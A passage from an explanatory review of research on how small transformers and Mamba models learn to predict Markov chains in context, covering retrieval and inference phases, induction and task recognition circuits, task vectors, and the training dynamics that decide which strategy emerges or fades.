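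Tokenization, the way the data are divided into input symbols, can remove a phase. Park and colleagues gave the model tokens that each stood for the current state and the transition that had led to it. This took 110 tokens, 100 for the possible transitions and 10 for the first state of a sequence. Counting these tokens already counts state pairs, so the model no longer needs attention to pair neighbouring symbols. Bigram retrieval became both the easier algorithm and the more accurate one on training chains, and the unigram retrieval phase disappeared.

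Because the statistical problem had not changed, this is good evidence that ease of computation helps determine which algorithm appears. Encoding can also affect how far a model generalizes. Lepage and colleagues found that more elaborate state encodings made predictions more robust on chains whose structure differed from that of the training chains.

### Mamba and chains with longer memory

Transformers find counting transitions awkward because a single attention layer can't easily match the current symbol with earlier symbols and also read what followed them. Mamba processes a sequence in order and carries a fixed-size memory from one step to the next. In the version that Bondaschi and colleagues analysed, the memory H changes by

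H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + (a term computed from the most recent symbols)

The factor a_t, between 0 and 1, controls how much of its old memory the model keeps. On ordinary Markov chains, the trained models set it to almost exactly 1, so they kept every past transition. A convolution combines a short window of neighbouring symbols, which lets each update record a pair. The model then reads out only the counts for the current symbol.

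Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer Mamba with a convolution window of two symbols can reproduce the add-constant counting rule exactly. In their experiments, the full model failed without its convolution, while a model that kept the convolution but lost the other nonlinear parts succeeded. For chains that depend on the last k symbols, the models needed a window of at least k + 1.

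Another experiment used a source that switched to a new random chain whenever a special symbol appeared, with probability 0.01 at each step. The best strategy is to discard the counts at every switch. The trained Mamba did this by setting a_t to zero at the special symbol and back to one afterwards.

Mamba's fixed memory is a disadvantage on chains of high order k, where each symbol depends on the previous k symbols. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that, at a given numerical precision, the memory any such recurrent model needs to match the counting rule closely grows exponentially with k. They contrast this with a three-layer transformer construction whose width grows only linearly with k, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that two layers are enough for chains of any order. The Mamba experiments did not use a fixed list of training chains, so whether Mamba would use retrieval if trained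 on a short list remains an open question.

In the cases so far, the number of past symbols that matter (the chain's order) was the same throughout training. When the order varies between prompts, a predictor has to work it out along with the transition probabilities. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that transformers trained on such mixtures follow the Bayes-optimal strategy, which weights each possible order by its posterior probability. This strategy combines a discrete choice among a few known orders with a continuous prior over transition probabilities, so it is neither purely retrieval nor purely inference.

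Judging whether first-order statistics explain the whole prompt requires more information than ordinary bigram inference, because the model needs the transitions from every symbol, not only those from the current one. *In-Context Occam's Razor* gives a construction in which a two-layer transformer computes all of these transitions at once, with one attention head in the first layer and V in the second, where V is the number of distinct symbols. Extending it to contexts of s symbols takes V^s heads in the second layer, so two-symbol contexts with a vocabulary of ten need 100 heads.

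The number of past symbols that help predict the next one can also vary within a sequence. In English spelling, for example, a "q" nearly determines the next letter, while after an "e" it helps to know the letters before it. Variable-order Markov chains have this property. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers' In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2026) compares transformers with context-tree weighting, a data compression algorithm that is optimal for these chains. The algorithm considers every rule for how far to look back after each recent history, up to a maximum length, and averages the rules' predictions, weighting each by how well its rule explains the sequence so far. Arranging the histories in a tree lets it compute this average efficiently, even though the number of rules is enormous.

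One-layer transformers failed to learn the task. Models with two or more layers could succeed, and adding layers improved performance modestly but noticeably. Attention-only networks appeared insufficient, although they are enough for fixed-order chains. To explain these results, Zhou and colleagues designed a transformer that performs context-tree weighting exactly, using two more layers than the maximum order of the chain. They also designed a two-layer version that blends the candidate predictions approximately from partial information, which would account for the performance of trained two-layer models. Both designs prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them.

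## Which circuits carry out these algorithms?

Gibson and colleagues examined trained two-layer models from each of the four phases to find out which circuits training produces for Markov chains. Each block's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so they could cut the connection between any two blocks separately.

The embedding, the four blocks and the final linear step have 15 connections between them, or 23 if the queries, keys and values count separately. Gibson and colleagues ran each model on 512 sequences and recorded each connection's vector. They then ablated one connection at a time by replacing its vector with the batch average, reran the sequences, and measured the change in the predictions using KL divergence. The average preserves the usual level of the signal but removes what is specific to each sequence.

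The researchers kept the connections with large effects and cut all the others at once, because cutting one at a time can mislead. They then tried adding or removing single connections, and three of the four circuits needed small corrections. In the final circuits, removing any connection made the predictions worse, and adding one helped little. The retrieval circuits come from models trained on 32 chains, and the inference circuits come from models trained on 1,024.

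### Pooling symbol counts

The circuit for unigram inference uses only the first layer. Attention spreads almost evenly over the prompt, so its output is a histogram of the symbols. For A A B A A, that is 0.8 times the vector for A plus 0.2 times the vector for B. The first feed-forward block turns the histogram into scores. These have to be logarithms of the probabilities because the final step exponentiates them, and taking logarithms requires a nonlinear block. Ablating the paths that carry the current symbol makes almost no difference.

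Unigram retrieval begins with the same histogram, but the first feed-forward block also uses the current symbol, and the second feed-forward block contributes too. Together, the two blocks identify the likely chains from the histogram and predict from those chains' stored rows. The tracing shows which information the computation uses and which blocks matter, but not which part of the computation each block performs.

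### The induction head

Bigram inference uses the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. A circuit called an induction head finds these symbols. It requires two attention layers, and researchers first identified it in large language models.

In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and copies that symbol into a separate set of directions in the residual stream. Each position then holds a pair: its own symbol and the previous one. In the second layer, the last position compares its own symbol with the copied symbol at every position and attends to the matches. For A A B A A, the last symbol is A:

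| Position | Own symbol | Copied symbol | Match with final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | A | A | yes |
| 3 | B | A | yes |
| 4 | A | B | no |
| 5 | A | A | yes |

The second layer averages the symbols at the matching positions (A, B and A), which gives A a share of 2/3. A feed-forward block can then convert the shares into scores. The add-one formula gives A 0.60 instead of 0.67, but the number of matches can't be calculated from the average alone. The gap between the two estimates closes as the prompt grows.

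The circuit has to store three things separately: a position's own symbol, the copied symbol and the output. Ten symbols take up at most ten directions, so three separate sets need at most 30 of the stream's 64 dimensions.

Gibson and colleagues also reduced the induction head to two adjustable numbers, δ and β. At position i, the first layer gives the previous position a weight of

e^δ / (e^δ + i − 1)

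and the second layer gives position j a weight proportional to exp(β m_j). Here m_j is the share of first-layer attention at position j that falls on symbols equal to the current one. When δ = β = 0, both layers average evenly and the circuit only counts symbols. At position 256, the previous symbol gets half the attention once δ reaches about 5.5. With both numbers very large, the circuit returns exactly the observed transition frequencies. How training drives them upwards belongs to the next section.

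The trained network differs from this textbook design in one way. Its second attention layer takes its queries, keys and values mainly from the first feed-forward block instead of directly from the symbols and their copies. An induction head doesn't need this extra step. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the block may clean up the pairs or re-encode them, and the result is the same matching operation.

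### The task recognition head

Bigram retrieval also starts by pairing each symbol with the previous one, but its second attention layer doesn't look for matches. It averages over the whole prompt. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head and describe it with two equations:

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

The first layer is the encoder λ, which turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors to produce the task vector φ_n. The second feed-forward block is the decoder ψ, which combines the task vector with the current symbol s_n to produce the prediction.

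Averaging is a sensible way to identify a chain because the log-likelihood of a prompt is a sum over its transitions. Suppose λ returned the logarithm of the ratio between a transition's probability under chain 1 and its probability under chain 2. In the two-chain example, that is log 4 = 1.39 for A→A, −1.39 for A→B, and zero for both transitions from B. The average over the four transitions in A A B A A is 0.35. Multiplying by four and exponentiating gives odds of 4 to 1 for chain 1, or a posterior of 0.80, the same as the bigram retrieval formula gave.

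The decoder as written receives the average but not the number of transitions. An average of 0.35 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 after four transitions and about a million to one after forty. The two equations therefore describe exact retrieval best on long prompts, where the posterior is nearly certain anyway.

The encoder has to be nonlinear. A linear encoder could only add a vector for the first symbol to a vector for the second, so the average would depend only on how often each symbol comes first and how often it comes second in a pair. For example, the prompts A A B B A and A B A B A each contain four pairs of adjacent symbols, of which two begin with A and two with B, and two end with A and two with B. Every linear encoding gives both prompts the same average, although the first contains an A→A transition and the second has none. A unit that computes max(0, [first is A] + [second is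 A] − 1), where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 otherwise, responds only to A→A, so it averages 1/4 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Attention averages its inputs linearly, so the feed-forward block has to supply the nonlinearity.

The decoder must also do something nonlinear, namely pick the right row from each stored chain and weight it by that chain's posterior. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, constructed a feed-forward block that does this, with one hidden unit for each combination of a chain d and a symbol j:

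unit(d, j) = max(0, posterior of d + [current symbol is j] − 1)

The unit for chain d and symbol j equals the posterior of d when the current symbol is j, and zero otherwise. Its output weights store chain d's row for j. After A A B A A, the two active units have values 0.8 and 0.2, so the block returns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which matches the retrieval formula. This shows only that such a circuit is possible. With 32 chains and ten symbols, it would need 320 units. The feed-forward blocks that Gibson and colleagues trained have 256, so their models must store the rows more compactly.

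Under some conditions a task recognition head can also perform bigram inference, without any induction head, which a later section takes up.

### What attention reveals about the phase

Gibson and colleagues measured attention throughout training to see whether these circuits appear when the outputs change phase. They recorded how much weight the first layer gives to the previous symbol, and how much the second layer gives to positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current symbol. They also computed the effective number of positions each layer attends to, which is the exponential of the entropy of its attention weights. This number is 256 when attention is spread equally over 256 positions, and 1 when it is all on a single position.

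| Phase | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference and unigram retrieval | Broad, little weight on the previous symbol | Not a distinguishing feature |
| Bigram inference | Focused on the previous symbol | Focused on matches |
| Bigram retrieval | Focused on the previous symbol | Broad, little matching |

These measurements reproduce the boundaries that Gibson and colleagues found by comparing outputs with formulas. The measurements can't distinguish the two unigram phases, because both pool the symbols in the same way. The two phases differ in what the feed-forward blocks do with the histogram, and finding this difference required ablation.

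### Swapping task vectors

Broad attention in the second layer is compatible with a task vector but doesn't show that the model uses one. Gibson and colleagues tested this by activation patching in a model trained on 128 chains. They ran the model on sequences from chain B and saved the output of the second attention layer at every position. Then they ran it on sequences from chain A, replacing that layer's outputs with the saved ones.

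The model now predicted using chain B's transition matrix. More exactly, its outputs resembled those of a retrieval formula that takes the posterior from the chain B sequence and the current symbol from the chain A sequence. In the two-chain example, putting chain 2's task vector into a long chain 1 prompt ending in A should lower the probability that the next symbol is also A from 0.8 to 0.2. If the prompt ended in B, the prediction should not change, because both chains give A a probability of 0.4 after B.

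This is strong evidence that the decoder receives information about the chain through the pooled vector and the current symbol by another route. The equivalent test on unigram retrieval, which replaced the output of the first attention layer, gave similar results.

Gibson and colleagues estimated how much information about the chain the task vector carries after 128 symbols. The estimate grew during training towards log₂ D bits, the amount needed to identify the chain. Visual maps of the vectors were consistent with this, showing diffuse clouds early in training and separate clusters, one per chain, later. The estimate assumes that vectors from the same chain form a Gaussian cloud. Gibson and colleagues left out the 64-chain model, whose estimate fell late in training, probably because of the method.

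A vector that identifies the chain might contain either the posterior or the raw transition frequencies, which a later block could use to compute the posterior. Linear probes can partly recover each from the other, so Gibson and colleagues built reference vectors optimised for one purpose and tested them on the other. The transformer's vectors did better than the reference at identifying chains, as long as there were not too many chains for the model's width, but never at recovering transition frequencies. The task vector therefore seems to represent the posterior.

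The circuit diagram is less well supported for larger training sets. With 64 and 128 training chains, models restricted to the traced connections predicted poorly, and restoring one connection at a time helped only slightly. Patching still worked in both, so these models still have the pooled task vector, but their other connections are more complicated than the diagram shows.

### Stored matrices in feed-forward neurons

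If a model retrieves transition matrices, it has to store them somewhere, and Park and colleagues had already looked in the second feed-forward block. Each of the block's 256 neurons adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Passing that vector alone through the model's final steps gives a list of ten probabilities. For each row of a training matrix, Park and colleagues picked the neuron whose list was closest to that row, then assembled the chosen lists into a reconstructed matrix. They did the same for matrices outside the training set.

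| Training chains | Phase at end of training | KL divergence, training chains | KL divergence, new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bigram retrieval | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | Bigram retrieval | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | Bigram inference | 0.17 | 0.18 |

An untrained model scored 0.34. With 4 chains, the reconstructions were good, and the neurons fitted training chains much better than new chains. This difference appeared as the model entered bigram retrieval. With 2,048 chains, the reconstructed rows were nearly uniform and barely resembled the originals.

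The 64-chain result is weaker than it first appears. The neurons fitted new chains almost as well as training chains, so most of the apparent success comes from choosing the best of 256 candidates. The 64 chains also have 640 rows, too many for each row to have its own neuron. Park and colleagues found that as the number of chains increased, reproducing a row took a weighted sum of more neurons, so a search through single neurons would miss much of what such a model stores.

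Park and colleagues' attention maps fit the circuits better. In a model with one attention head per layer, trained on 64 chains, the first layer attended broadly at step 189, during unigram inference. By step 855, during bigram inference, the first layer focused on the previous symbol and the second on matches. At step 110,133, during bigram retrieval, the second layer's attention was nearly uniform again. Park and colleagues called this evidence preliminary and left interventions to future work. The maps show components that the algorithms would need, but the patching experiments are much better evidence that the model uses them.

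### Task vectors as a map of the posterior

In the two-layer circuits, the second attention layer has to focus on matches for inference but average broadly for retrieval. Deeper models have more layers with which to do both. Yan and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on biased dice and on Markov chains with six symbols, and a sixteen-layer transformer on linear regression. They studied the activations but did not trace circuits.

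Their task vectors differ from those of Gibson and colleagues, who used the output of one attention block on one prompt. Yan and colleagues average the whole residual stream at a given layer over many long prompts from one task, then subtract the average over all tasks. They propose that an activation is roughly

overall mean + Σ_d β_d θ_d + ν(current symbol)

where θ_d is the task vector for task d, β_d is its weight and ν is a vector for the current symbol. They break this down into four properties:

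- Stability: on long prompts, the task and the current symbol together determine the activation.
- Decoupling: the task and the current symbol make separate contributions that add up.
- Interpolation: on shorter prompts, the activation contains a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights that are at least zero and sum to one.
- Posterior alignment: those weights match the Bayesian posterior over the training tasks.

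With three training tasks, the first property held well. At the end of the prompt, the task and current symbol explained at least about 92% of the variance in every layer that Yan and colleagues reported. The weights also closely followed the exact posterior as the prompt grew.

Task and symbol were no longer decoupled in the last two layers of the Markov model, where 42% and 51% of the variance they explained came from their interaction. In the dice model, the interaction's share never exceeded 1.3%. The algorithms would lead us to expect this difference, because a die has the same probabilities after every roll, while a Markov prediction depends jointly on the chain and the current symbol, so the model has to combine them before the output. The interpolation formula also fitted those two layers poorly, with R² values of 0.60 and 0.52, against nearly 1 in most others. The description of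 task vectors as a map of the posterior therefore applies mainly to the middle of the network.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the task component of an activation with a random mixture of the three task vectors, and compared the output with the same mixture of the three tasks' predictions. The KL divergence between the two was 0.03 for dice and 0.06 for Markov chains, compared with 0.11 and 0.23 without the intervention. When they relabelled the task vectors or rotated them within their plane, the divergence was between 0.14 and 0.20. An activation's effect on the rest of the network thus depends on its specific position in the plane.

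### Retrieval and inference in one model

To get both strategies in one model, Yan and colleagues drew 90% of the training sequences from three common tasks and the rest from up to 1,024 rare tasks. When they tested the models on new tasks, the activations lay largely in the plane spanned by the common tasks' vectors if training had included few rare tasks, but almost entirely outside it if training had included many.

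A two-dimensional plane is too small for inference on new chains. After a given symbol, a chain with six symbols has five free probabilities, and a smooth readout can't recover five independent numbers from two. Yan and colleagues prove a general version of this argument, which shows that the activations must leave the plane but not that they must become orthogonal to it. Low overlap doesn't mean much on its own, because a random direction among 128 dimensions would have only about 1.6% of its squared length in a given plane. The fall from high overlap during training is more informative.

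The best evidence comes from removing one set of directions at a time. In the table, 100% means the removal cancelled all the improvement the model normally gets from reading the prompt, and higher values mean performance fell further.

| Experiment | Task plane removed: common tasks | Task plane removed: new tasks | Orthogonal directions removed: common tasks | Orthogonal directions removed: new tasks |
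|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each removal mainly damaged one ability and left the other almost intact. Yan and colleagues searched for the orthogonal directions using data from rare tasks, so the choice wasn't neutral, and they subtracted more than the full signal along them. But removing random directions in the same way reduced performance by only 2% to 3%, so the size of the subtraction can't explain the damage. The separation disappears in the last layers, where both strategies have to produce the same kind of output.

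The prompt's statistics are linearly readable from the orthogonal directions, as inference would require. It is unknown whether an induction head puts the statistics there. Yan and colleagues say that the directions don't amount to a mechanism for handling new tasks.

### Where task vectors fail

Yan and colleagues also constructed a problem on which their framework should fail. Each task is one of the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets, which are like (()()) but longer. The generator fills a sequence with random background symbols, then overwrites about a quarter of the positions with the task's brackets, in order.

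Stability fails here even though the model's loss is close to the best possible. A Markov prediction needs only the task and the current symbol, but a closing bracket may match an opening one far back, so no fixed window of recent symbols is sure to include both. Where such long-range matching mattered, the last three brackets left nearly all the variance in the activations unexplained, and the current number of unclosed brackets left 58% to 84% unexplained. The full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3% unexplained, so the model had kept the whole history instead of compressing it into a short summary.

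The other properties depend on stability. Decoupling implies stability, and posterior alignment implies decoupling once the posterior has settled on one task. The interpolation formula also requires stability, because once the task is settled, only the current symbol can change the activation. Without stability, an average over prompts from one task can still be computed, but it no longer describes the model's state at any particular moment. Long memory alone doesn't cause this failure, since all four properties held for Markov chains of order up to ten once Yan and colleagues replaced the current symbol with a window as long as the chain's order.

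## What decides which strategy wins during training?

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, two-layer, attention-only models began with uniform predictions, quickly moved to unigram inference, and stayed there through a long plateau in the loss before switching to bigram inference. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, similar models went through one more stage, using single symbols, then pairs, then triples. One-layer models never switched to pairs.

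A rough explanation for the plateau is that an induction head needs a first layer that copies the previous symbol and a second layer that looks for matches, and neither helps much without the other. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* suggests how training gets past this, using a simplified model with one matrix for matching symbols and one weight for each distance back. In this model, the first training step strengthens matches between equal symbols about four times as much as matches between different ones, so the second layer starts to improve at once. The distance weights initially favour the current position, which doesn't help an induction head. The weight for one position back becomes the largest only at the second step, when the matching is already partly right.

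### Two small biases

Gibson and colleagues developed a fuller theory for an unlimited supply of chains, where there is no fixed list to retrieve from. Because all ten symbols are statistically interchangeable, they could replace most of the weight matrices in an attention-only transformer with single numbers. The output of this reduced model is a weighted average of four predictions:

- w_A: repeat the current symbol
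- w_B: average the symbols using the first layer's attention
- w_C: average the symbols using the second layer's attention
- w_D: average the symbols through both layers in turn

At the start of training, attention is uniform, so w_B, w_C and w_D all multiply the same prediction, the symbol counts. Repeating the current symbol is a poor guess for these chains, and w_A soon falls to zero. The model then does unigram inference, with w_B, w_C and w_D each at one third.

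The reduced model went through the same plateau and sudden drop as the full transformer. Only two of its attention parameters changed much. These were δ and β, the strengths of the induction head's attention to the previous symbol and to matches. Near the plateau, where both are zero, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ unigram loss − c_β β − c_δ δ

A rough calculation that replaces the sums in the loss with their averages gives zero for both coefficients and leaves only a term in βδ. This product is positive whether β and δ are both positive or both negative, so training could go either way. Gibson and colleagues found that a more careful calculation gives two small positive coefficients, which tilt the loss towards the induction head.

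The bias in δ arises because the next symbol is slightly more likely than its overall share suggests to be the one that came just before the current symbol. A two-symbol chain shows why. If the chain switches symbols with probability 0.1, the next symbol equals the one two places earlier with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If it switches with probability 0.9, the answer is again 0.82. Symbol counts alone would give 0.5 in both cases. A little extra attention to the previous symbol therefore improves the w_B prediction, whether chains tend to stick or to alternate. For V equally treated symbols and the flat prior,

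c_δ ≈ F / 3L, with F = (V − 1) / (V² + V)

which makes F about 0.08 for ten symbols. The finished induction head doesn't use the w_B prediction at all, so the push in the right direction is partly luck.

The same effect explains a strange pattern in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. Shortly before the induction head formed, the first layer favoured looking back one, three or five places over two or four, although only looking back one place is useful. Sticking and alternating chains push in the same direction at odd distances and cancel out at even ones.

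The bias in β takes longer to explain. Suppose that the current symbol is A and that B often follows A in this chain. Wherever a B occurs in the prompt, an A has often just come before it, so the share of As up to that point is slightly higher than usual. If the second layer gives more weight to positions with more As in their history, it gives more weight to Bs, which are likely to come next. One additional A changes the share at position i by only about 1/i, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/L is roughly log L. This gives

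c_β ≈ I log L / 3L

where I is positive for any chain in which the current symbol affects the next one. The calculation has another term whose sign Gibson and colleagues couldn't prove, but it was negligible in their numerical checks.

These coefficients set how fast β and δ grow along the plateau. If all symbols were equally common, I would equal F, and β would grow about 7.5 times as fast as δ at L = 1,024. Both grow steadily at first, but attention to the previous symbol rises more than proportionally with δ. At position 256, the first layer gives that symbol 1% of its attention when δ = 1 and 7% when δ = 3. Once both parameters are around 1, the loss drops sharply and the model rapidly reaches bigram inference.

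To test the role of the bias in δ, Gibson and colleagues randomly redrew the second-to-last symbol of each generated sequence, which destroys the short-range correlation but leaves the rest of the sequence intact. As the theory predicts, β still grew in proportion to training time t, while δ grew as t² instead of t. Without its own bias, δ depends on β to grow, much as the first layer in the stripped-down model learns only after the second does.

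### Formation time and the limits of the theory

Because β grows faster, at a speed proportional to (log L)/L, the induction head should take time of order L/log L to form. This estimate applies when the model predicts only the symbol after a sequence of fixed length. In ordinary autoregressive training, the model predicts at every position, and averaging over the shorter prompts gives about 2L/(log L)². Doubling the sequence length from 512 to 1,024 would multiply the time by about 1.8 for fixed-length training and 1.6 for autoregressive training.

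Gibson and colleagues checked the scaling in the reduced model, then in a less restricted network with learned embeddings, full attention matrices and a final feed-forward block. Both formulas fit the second network well when it used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and encoded position with a learned bias for each distance.

Other standard choices broke the agreement. AdamW, the optimizer behind most modern transformers, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This largely cancels the effect of sequence length on gradient size, and the formation time in autoregressive training became roughly constant. In fixed-length training with AdamW, the formation time still depended somewhat on length, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to noise from small batches. The predicted scaling failed when they used rotary embeddings together with AdamW. Starting from very small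 attention and embedding weights also changed how β and δ grew.

The main transformer in the phase map uses both AdamW and rotary embeddings, so the theory's formula for the timing of the switch doesn't carry over to it. The theory still explains well why the switch is sudden and why it goes in the right direction.

### A race between circuits

When models train on a limited list of chains, unigram retrieval competes with the induction head. Gibson and colleagues' models went from unigram inference to unigram retrieval when the list had fewer than about 94 chains, and formed an induction head when it had more. The researchers located this boundary by searching for the smallest number of chains at which the second layer's attention to matches exceeded 0.45 within 10,000 training steps.

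They explain the boundary as a race. Storing the chains takes longer when there are more of them, but forming an induction head does not. Suppose the network blends the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

p = g p_a + (1 − g) p_b

Here g is a gate between 0 and 1. For a given sequence, training changes the gate in proportion to the difference in the probabilities the two circuits gave to the correct next symbol:

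dg/dt ∝ p_a − p_b

If circuit a assigns the correct symbol a probability of 0.3 and circuit b assigns it 0.2, the gate shifts towards a. The gate also scales how much each circuit learns. At g = 0.9, the gradient is multiplied by 0.9 for circuit a and by 0.1 for circuit b. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide which circuit wins, even when the circuit that falls behind would eventually have predicted better.

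If this account is right, runs close to the boundary should split into two groups. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on the same 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

They also changed how quickly each circuit formed, one circuit at a time. In one experiment, they cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous symbol to a tenth of its normal size, and trained for longer to compensate. The model's outputs for any given weights stayed the same, but the induction head formed more slowly, and the boundary roughly doubled. In the other experiment, they gave the second feed-forward block a learned vector identifying the chain that had produced each sequence. Retrieval then developed faster, and the boundary rose about tenfold.

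The smaller effect, from reducing a gradient, is better evidence for a race because this change affects neither the network's capacity nor the best loss each strategy can reach. Supplying the chain's identity speeds up retrieval, but it also makes retrieval more accurate, because the model no longer has to work out the chain from the prompt.

Slowing one circuit moved the boundary in the experiment, which would not have happened if the network simply adopted whichever of the two strategies had the lower ideal loss. Such a network would also switch at some value of D, because symbol counts become less able to tell the chains apart as their number grows, and the loss of ideal unigram retrieval eventually rises above that of bigram inference.

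### An earlier version of the race

The idea of a race comes from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), which studied a simpler classification problem. The task used D randomly drawn items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each prompt contained L labelled items, usually 100, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. The network could either remember each item's label or find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label. In a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward block, the switch from remembering to copying came at about D = 10,000.

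Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the feed-forward block does the remembering, the attention layer does the copying, and the network adds their scores. They described copying with two numbers: β, for how strongly attention favours the matching item, and w, for how strongly the label it finds affects the answer. Early in training,

dw/dt = (c/L)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c/L) w e^β

where c is the average probability that the feed-forward block still gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on what the block has memorized. At first c is 0.5. As the block memorizes the items, c falls towards zero, and so does the learning speed of the attention layer. If memorization finishes first, there is no error left from which the attention layer could learn, and copying never develops.

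The time needed to learn copying grows in proportion to L. For the time needed to memorize the items, Nguyen and Reddy had no theory, so they trained feed-forward networks separately and found that it grew roughly as D^0.7. The boundary lies where the two times are equal, which gives

D* ∝ L^(1/0.7) ≈ L^1.43

In the full one-layer transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41, so doubling the number of items in the prompt would raise the boundary by a factor of about 2.7. The result is impressive because the prediction combines a calculation about attention with measurements on separate networks.

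The measurements are also evidence against limited storage as the reason transformers learn to copy. Given enough time, the feed-forward networks could memorize 50,000 items, five times as many as at the boundary, so a transformer near the boundary learned to copy before it ran out of storage.

The theory also explains the split between seeds. The time to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial value of β, so small differences in that value lead to large differences in timing. In about 250 runs with around 9,700 items, copying usually appeared early or not at all.

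Copying also depends on a small statistical bias. In a random prompt, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the more common one, because the matching item counts toward it. This bias pushes w in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy removed it by giving every prompt equal numbers of both labels, the boundary rose greatly and many more runs failed to learn copying.

### The upper boundary

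The strategy a model learns first may not last. In the Markov chain models, bigram retrieval can later replace the induction head. Ideal retrieval has a lower training loss than the induction head for any finite list of chains, so any upper limit on the number of chains at which retrieval takes over must come from what the network can do.

Gibson and colleagues estimated this boundary in two ways. In one, they measured how long after the induction head formed the training loss took to fall below the loss of ideal bigram inference. Getting below that loss requires some memorization. The waiting time grew roughly as 1/(D₂ − D)², where D₂ is the upper boundary, and the best fit put D₂ at about 7,000. On this curve, halving the distance to the boundary roughly quadruples the wait.

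They also counted how many chains each model had memorized. A chain counted if the model's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than that of bigram inference, since models trained on unlimited chains varied by about that much by chance. Above about 256 chains, models memorized only some of their list, and the fraction kept falling as the list grew. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. No finite training run can show that a model will never switch, so both estimates are extrapolations, and agreement to within a factor of 1.4 is about as much as one could expect.

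To find out what sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a small model of the task recognition head that receives symbol pairs directly, averages them, and cannot form an induction head. They measured how many chains it could learn before retrieval stopped beating bigram inference. Making the encoder deeper hardly raised the limit, but removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut it by a factor of about ten. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 numbers, which is enough to hold a complete ten-by-ten transition matrix.

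These results suggest that recognising a chain is fairly easy and that turning its code into the right probabilities is the bottleneck. They don't explain the value of 5,000 to 7,000. The small model reached its limit at roughly a hundred chains when its decoder had a single hidden layer, as in the full transformer, so the full model must have some way of storing chains that the small one lacks.

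Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, found a transition between strategies that doesn't depend on how fast each one is learned. They studied linear regression with a single attention layer that has no softmax and no feed-forward block. After some simplification, the layer's prediction is a linear function of a table of averages from the prompt. Fitting the model then becomes an ordinary ridge regression, so they could write down the final weights directly, without modeling how the weights change during training.

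The results are exact in the limit where the input dimension becomes very large, with the number of tasks and the prompt length growing in proportion to it and the number of training sequences in proportion to its square. The model tends to specialise in the training tasks when there are few tasks per dimension, and learns to handle new ones when there are many. A plausible geometric explanation is that a few task vectors cover only some directions in space, so a linear model can lower its loss by favouring those directions. Many task vectors cover all directions almost evenly, so the model has no directions to favour.

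Raventós and colleagues found that their threshold roughly doubled whenever the dimension did, which also fits a boundary proportional to the dimension. Lu and colleagues set out to explain those experiments, and tests on full transformers showed the same scaling.

The theories are compatible because they concern different boundaries. Gibson and colleagues argue that previous work disagreed about speed and capacity because some experiments tested the boundary where inference first appears and others tested the boundary above which it stays. Their upper boundary only loosely resembles the transition in linear attention, because a linear model can bias its predictions towards the training tasks but has no circuit that identifies one task and looks up its stored answer.

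### Why a working strategy can fade

Aaditya Singh and colleagues first reported the loss of in-context learning in 2023, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers to label images, with labelled examples in each prompt. The models learned to use the examples, then gradually stopped as training continued.

With Markov chains, a lower training loss explains why retrieval eventually takes over. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification problem, copying already gives the right answer on the training data, so there is little left to gain by memorizing. In their theory, memorization becomes extremely slow once copying works, but it doesn't stop. The copying circuit then fades because of regularisation, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. After copying has formed, the loss is roughly

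loss ≈ m e^(−w) + λw²/2

where λ is the strength of the penalty and m measures what the feed-forward block has yet to memorize, from 1 at the start down to 0. The value of w that minimises this satisfies w e^w = m/λ. With λ = 0.001, w is 5.25 when m = 1, and the attention layer on its own would give the correct label a probability of 0.995. When m has fallen to 0.001, w is only 0.57, and the probability is 0.64. The network still answers correctly on the training items, but it no longer copies reliably for new ones.

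Without the penalty, w would keep growing and copying would last. Nguyen and Reddy saw copying fade in their transformer when they regularised the attention layer more heavily than the feed-forward block and trained for much longer. They note that it is hard to tell how a single penalty affects different circuits in larger models.

### A hybrid of memory and context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined more closely what replaces the lost ability. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters, with 20 pictures per class. Each prompt contained two labelled pictures, then a query picture from the same class as one of them. Every class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could answer either by matching the query to an example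 in the prompt or by remembering the class's label.

What remained at the end was a mixture of the two. The model remembered which label belonged to the query, but gave that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. They told the strategies apart by changing the prompts:

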